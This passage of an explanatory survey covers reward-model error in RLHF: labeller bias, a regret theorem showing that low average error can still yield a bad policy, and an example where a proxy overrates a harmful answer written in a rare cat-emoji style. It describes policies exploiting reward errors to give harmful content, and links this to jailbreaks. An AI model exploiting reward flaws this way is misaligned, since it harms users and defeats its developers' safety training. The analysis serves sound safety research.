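Suppose labellers overrate a confident answer by 0.5 points on average, and individual ratings have a standard deviation of 2. With 25 ratings, a set defined by the 95 per cent confidence interval extends 0.78 points either side of the average rating and contains the true value about three times in four. With 10,000 ratings, the set extends only 0.04 points either side and almost certainly excludes the true value, because the extra ratings shrink it without correcting the labellers' bias.

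To cover the bias, developers would have to add a margin that does not shrink. They could estimate it by having more careful judges rate some of the same answers, but those judges may share the bias.

### Low training error does not ensure low regret

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025), by Lukas, Leon Lang, Joar Skalse and three other researchers, shows that even a reward model with a very small average error can lead to a bad policy.

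Let $D$ be the distribution of prompts and responses used to train the reward model. Let $\xi$ be the largest average error allowed under $D$, as a fraction of the true reward's range. Scale regret so that the best policy has regret 0 and the worst has regret 1. Then $D$ is safe if every reward model with an average error of at most $\xi$ leads to a policy with regret below some limit $L$.

Any distribution that gives every response some probability is safe if $\xi$ is small enough. For a single prompt, it is sufficient that

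$$\xi<\frac{L}{\sqrt2}\,\min_y D(y).$$

If the rarest response has a probability of one in a million and $L=0.1$, the average error must be below about $7\times10^{-8}$ of the reward's range. The bound is tight to within a factor of $\sqrt2$, so developers could not relax it much.

For a fixed $\xi$, $D$ is unsafe if some policy has regret of at least $L$ and gives only responses whose combined probability under $D$ is below $\xi$. A reward model can overrate just those responses and be correct on everything else, with little effect on its average error. A similar result holds for training with a penalty on the policy, although the bad responses then have to be rarer.

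In an example from Lukas, a chatbot receives a harmful request that it should refuse. Answer A is a refusal, with a true reward of 1. Answer B gives the harmful information in ordinary prose, and answer C gives it with a cat emoji in place of every space. Both have a true reward of 0. Suppose the reference policy, which also supplies the training data, produces A 60 per cent of the time, B 39.9 per cent and C 0.1 per cent. The proxy scores A and B correctly but gives C a score of 10, so its average error is only 0.01.

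The next table shows how often different methods would then give answer C.

| Training rule | Answer C | Assumption that would make the rule safe |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise the proxy reward | 100% | The highest-scoring answer is good |
| KL penalty, $\beta=1$ | 92% | Errors on rare answers are small relative to $\beta$ |
| Worst regret, total error up to 10 | 95% | The total error is small relative to the differences between answers |
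| Worst value, average error up to 0.01 | 0.2% | The average error is small and the data cover a good policy |
| KL plus chi-squared penalty, $\beta=1$ | 0.8% | The average error is small relative to $\beta$ |
| Quantilizer, best 10% | 1% | The reference policy rarely gives very harmful answers |
| Max-min, correlation 0.83 | 1.6% | The correlation is correct and the data cover the answers |
| Lowest of two reward models, $\beta=1$ | 0.05% or 92% | At least one model scores C correctly |

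The regret result shows that the guarantee can be weak even when the true reward lies inside the set. The true reward differs from the proxy by exactly 10 points, so it is within the budget. The policy's worst-case regret over the set is 0.95, and its actual regret is also 0.95. A larger budget would only move the policy towards giving each answer a third of the time. Limiting the average error to 0.01, instead of limiting the total error, doesn't help either. Regret training still gives C 95 per cent of the time, because rarely giving C would lead to high regret if C were excellent.

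The chi-squared penalty works here because it limits how much a policy can gain by favoring rare responses. If a response starts with probability $p$ and the average error is at most $\xi$, the proxy can overrate the response by up to $\xi/p$. The combined penalty lets the response's probability grow by a factor of at most roughly its score divided by $\beta$, so the probability ends up at most about $p\times\xi/(p\beta)=\xi/\beta$, however rare the response was.

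This protection works only if the average error in the scores themselves is small, and comparison data may not show whether it is. About one in 500 pairs sampled from the reference policy includes C, so a reward model could get all of those pairs wrong and lose at most 0.2 percentage points of accuracy, whether it scored C at 10 or 1,000. If the score were 1,000, even the chi-squared policy would give C about 99 per cent of the time. Developers could prevent this by limiting the range of the scores.

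Collecting better data does not always help. If the harmful answer can appear in more than 100 distinct styles, at least one of them must make up less than 1 per cent of any dataset, so no dataset is safe at $\xi=0.01$.

The theorem shows that a bad reward model can have a low training error, but it doesn't show that ordinary training is likely to produce one. Lukas notes that deep learning often does much better than its worst case, and calls the result weak evidence that current methods are not ready for high-stakes use. The summary suggests that the result may help explain jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training, but leaves open how often the worst case occurs in practice.

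### Making the set smaller with known structure

Developers can reduce excessive caution by leaving out reward functions that nobody would plausibly hold, as Liu and colleagues did by using weighted sums of known features.

Suppose one answer scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.7 for brevity, and another scores 0.6 for both. The first is better under any non-negative weights that add up to one, so developers can choose it without knowing the weights. If the set instead allowed any answer's reward to be off by 0.2, it would include rewards that favour the second answer, and the choice would be uncertain.

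But suppose people also care about safety, on which the first answer scores 0 and the second scores 1. If safety has half the weight and the other two features share the rest equally, the true reward is 0.4 for the first answer and 0.8 for the second. The structured set excludes this reward, so optimizing over the set selects the worse answer and gives no indication that the choice is uncertain. Linear max-min training lost its worst-case advantage in the same way.

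Developers could allow for missing features by adding a limited error to the weighted sum. They would then have to decide how large that error could be, which is the original problem on a smaller scale. The weighted sum still helps if developers have better evidence about the features than about the reward as a whole.
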